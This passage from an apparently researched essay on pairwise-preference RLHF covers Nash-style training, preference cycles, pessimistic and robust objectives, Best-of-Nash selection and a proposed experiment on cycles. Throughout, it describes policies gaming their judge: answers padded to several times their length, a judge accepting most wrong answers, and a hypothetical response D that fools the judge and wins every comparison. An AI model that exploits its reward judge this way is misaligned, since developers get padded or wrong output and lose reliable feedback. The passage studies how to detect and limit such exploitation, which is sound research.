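The setting was unusually vulnerable because the model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. With reasoning allowed, accuracy was between 76% and 88%, and the gap between approval and accuracy was only 9 to 13 points. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the candidate's. This fix requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that can be matched exactly, so it does not carry over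 directly to essays or advice.

Zhou's experiments involve no comparisons between responses and no preference cycles. They show that pointwise judging can be badly exploited, but they don't show whether a pairwise judge would have done better on the same task.

Nash-style training also shows signs of exploitation. In the main DNO runs of Tsai and colleagues, the average answer from Llama 3.1 8B grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters over three rounds, and Mistral 7B's grew from 1,375 to 7,506. DPO on a fixed dataset left both models' answers at roughly their original length. DNO also raised length-controlled win rates, so some of the extra text may have been useful.

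### Progress around a loop

Cycles create a separate problem. In the example without D, a policy trained repeatedly against its latest version can move from A to C to B and back to A.

| Version | Answer | Win rate against the previous version | Win rate against version 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | A | – | 50% |
| **1** | C | 55% | 55% |
| **2** | B | 60% | 35% |
| **3** | A | 65% | 50% |

If a developer converted each win over the previous version into an Elo difference and added the differences, the loop would show an apparent gain of about 213 points, even though version 3 is identical to version 0.

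So far the policy has only gone in a circle, but the same loop could make it worse. Suppose the last step leads to A′, a slightly worse version of A that still beats B 64% of the time. Each new policy beats the one before it, yet the last is worse than the first. Further loops could lower its quality again. In a similar argument that decision theorists call a money pump, someone with cyclic preferences pays a small fee for each swap and ends up with the original item and less money.

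If the judge's verdicts follow a scalar reward, each win means a higher reward, so a policy can't go through a series of wins and end up with a response that would lose to the first one. Even so, the judge may still reward the wrong thing.

The loop is harder to exploit when training samples several responses, as it usually does. If a group contains both A and A′, A does better than A′ against B, so training favours A. Quality falls only if the policy finds A′ but not A, or if the judge can't tell them apart. This argument shows how cycles could contribute to judge exploitation, but it isn't evidence that they do in actual training runs.

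### Pessimism about the judge

Another approach is to penalize responses about which the judge may be wrong. Gupta and colleagues use "preference hacking" for policies that exploit a learned preference model outside the data that supports it. Their basic objective looks for a policy that does well under the worst preference function consistent with the data:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(\pi \succ \pi').$$

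This is a pessimistic version of the Nash objective, and it can backfire without a further restriction. Suppose $y_1$ always beats $y_2$ in the data, but the data contain no comparisons with $y_3$.

1. If the rival answers $y_3$, the worst case is that $y_3$ beats both other responses. The policy then wins only through ties with itself, with probability $\pi(y_3)/2$.
2. If the rival answers $y_1$, the worst case is that $y_1$ beats $y_3$. The policy then wins with probability $\pi(y_1)/2$.
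3. The smaller of these is largest when $\pi(y_1) = \pi(y_3) = 1/2$, which guarantees a win rate of 25%.

Half the time, the pessimistic policy gives an answer nobody has evaluated, because the rival might use it. A pessimistic scalar reward avoids this problem by giving unfamiliar answers a low score. Gupta and colleagues fix the pairwise version by restricting the rival to responses that the data cover, so the policy can always answer $y_1$.

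If $p^*$ is the true preference function, their restricted policy satisfies

$$p^*(\pi \succ \pi') \ge \tfrac12 - 2\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$$

against every covered rival $\pi'$. Here $\varepsilon$ bounds how much the plausible preference functions disagree on the data, and $C \ge 1$ measures how far the covered policies may move from it. Even with $C = 1$ and an average disagreement of 1%, the guarantee is only a 30% win rate.

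The practical algorithm, P3O, trains the policy against a moving average of its past versions while adjusting the preference model to make the policy lose. A penalty discourages the adjusted model from departing from the original model's outputs on familiar pairs. A variant, PRPO, does the same with a Bradley–Terry reward. Gupta and colleagues compared both with Nash-EMA and with REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method that used a scalar reward. The table gives win rates between each method's best checkpoints, judged by Gemini 1.5 Flash.

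| | Summarization | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash-EMA over REINFORCE** (pairwise over scalar) | 51% | 71% |
| **P3O over PRPO** (pairwise over scalar, both pessimistic) | 53% | 59% |
| **PRPO over REINFORCE** (pessimistic over ordinary, scalar) | 58% | 46% |
| **P3O over Nash-EMA** (pessimistic over ordinary, pairwise) | 66% | 33% |

On summarization, pessimism made more difference than pairwise preferences. Nash-EMA and REINFORCE produced unusually long summaries, while both pessimistic methods stayed near the length of the preferred summaries in the data.

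Nash-EMA came out ahead in the helpfulness results, but the evaluator seems to have shared the training judge's bias toward long answers. Nash-EMA's answers were 40% to 50% longer than those of the pessimistic methods, and more than half of them were lists. P3O and PRPO did much better against Nash-EMA when the evaluator was told to look for concise as well as helpful answers. An outside judge can therefore miss exploitation if it has the same bias as the training judge.

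Pessimism also works with scalar rewards. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a policy trained on a pessimistic reward avoided reward hacking without a KL penalty, even though it moved far from the reference. Gupta and colleagues found that REINFORCE inflated its summaries even though it stayed closer to the reference than P3O. Distance from the reference is therefore a poor measure of exploitation.

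In the example with D, pessimism helps if D is unlike anything in the training data. But if the data contain many labels from people whom D also fooled, every plausible preference function favours D, and the pessimistic policy chooses it.

### Planning for a different judge

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) also lets an adversary change the judge, but within a fixed budget. The policy must do well against any rival under any preference table whose KL divergence from the original, summed over all pairs, is at most $\rho$.

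They tested this on cycles of three responses, with one narrow preference (51.5% to 54%) and two wide ones (75% to 90%). A small error can reverse the narrow preference and turn one response into a Condorcet winner. For example, if the preferences are 52.5%, 82.5% and 82.5%, the Nash policy chooses each response in the narrow pair 48% of the time. If the 52.5% falls to 47.5%, the Nash policy always chooses the same one of those two responses, but the old mixture does almost as well, losing to it only 52.4% of the time.

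The adversary in the experiments could also shift the wide links. When Ahmed and colleagues trained and tested with the same budget, the robust policy improved the worst-case value, a win rate adjusted for KL penalties, on all 60 games, by 0.016 to 0.049 on average. Planning for too large an error could make the policy worse than the ordinary Nash policy, as happened when the training budget was 0.4 and the actual budget was 0.1 or less.

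A budget of this size would not protect against D. Turning just one of D's 90% wins into a tie costs

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51,$$

which is more than the largest training budget in these games. Without a KL penalty, the robust policy would still always answer D. The method protects against narrow preferences that might be wrong, but a judge can also be confidently wrong.

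Ahmed and colleagues also trained a small language model to write summaries, with PairRM as the judge. Three outside judges preferred the robust policy to a Nash-MD policy in five of six comparisons, with win rates of 58% to 73%, and the sixth was nearly a tie at 49%. This is some evidence that the robust policy relied less on preferences specific to PairRM. But the robust method also trains a separate opponent, unlike Nash-MD, so the gain may not come only from robustness. Cycles probably don't explain the gain, since only 1.4% of PairRM's triples were cyclic.

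### Nash policies without training

Developers can also use a pairwise judge to choose among a model's answers without training the model. The usual selection method, best-of-$N$, instead draws $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest scalar reward. If the reward model is flawed, a larger $N$ gives more chances to find a response that exploits it.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) replaces the scalar reward with a game. Its Best-of-Nash method has the judge compare every pair of samples, uses linear programming to find the Nash mixture from the resulting table, and draws an answer from that mixture. With 64 samples, it raised the win rate against reference answers from 62.9% to 73.5% on summarization and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback prompts. A model not used to choose the answers judged the results, so the gains do not just reflect the selecting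 judge's approval.

Best-of-Nash can still select D. If the model writes D 0.1% of the time, D has about a 6% chance of appearing in 64 samples and about a 63% chance in 1,000. Whenever D appears, it beats all the other samples, so the method returns it. More samples therefore increase the risk, as they do with a scalar reward.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that with enough samples, the duality gap under people's true preferences is at most $3\varepsilon C$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the judge's root-mean-square error on pairs of the model's own samples, and $C$ is one divided by the probability of the model's rarest response. If that probability is 0.1%, then $C = 1{,}000$, and even an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 30, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 1.

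No method can improve on this bound in general by more than a constant factor. Hosseini and colleagues construct a judge that slightly prefers one response to all the others, and two possible sets of true preferences. The response the judge prefers is best in the first case, but a second response narrowly beats it in the other. Neither case contains a preference cycle. The judge's verdicts are the same in both, so no method that relies on them can determine which response to choose.

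For scalar rewards, the best possible bound grows only with the square root of coverage, and coverage is measured for the target policy rather than for every possible rival. A judge's errors can therefore do more harm under general preferences in the worst case. General preferences allow more kinds of judge, but they also require protection against rivals that the model almost never samples.

### Isolating the effect of cycles

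None of these studies isolates cycles as a cause of judge exploitation. The ByteDance runs used fixed anchors, Zhou's judge scored answers separately, and Tsai and colleagues trained on labels that were always consistent with a ranking. Gupta and colleagues used a preference model that could represent cycles, but they did not report how often it produced them. Their comparisons between policies show no cycle on either task. Tripathi and colleagues measured intransitivity at 7.6% and 10.8% for two Llama 3 judges, but they used different judges and data to test distracting features.

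A controlled test would need judges with the same biases but different cycles. Splitting preferences into a ranking part and a cyclic part offers a way to build them.

1. Choose tasks on which a script can measure quality, and define a preference table for the possible responses.
2. Build one judge from the full table and another from its ranking part alone. In the running example, the second judge has probabilities of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, which give the same Bradley–Terry rewards as the full table when the three responses are equally common.
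3. Give both judges the same bias, such as a fixed increase in log-odds for each paragraph of padding.
4. Add a third judge with no cycles but with enough extra errors to match the cyclic judge's overall accuracy. Otherwise, cycles and lower accuracy would be confounded.
5. Train the same starting model against each judge over several runs, with the same algorithm and penalty.
6. Track quality, padding, and win rates against both the starting model and the strongest rival that a separate training run can find.

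If padding grows equally under all three judges, the bias causes it and cycles add nothing. If quality falls further under the cyclic judge than under the one with matched accuracy, cycles contribute to exploitation. If the cyclic judge only makes the policy easier for a rival to beat, cycles prevent convergence without helping the policy exploit the judge. Repeating the runs with a scalar reward fitted once to each judge's verdicts would show whether the damage depends on self-play.
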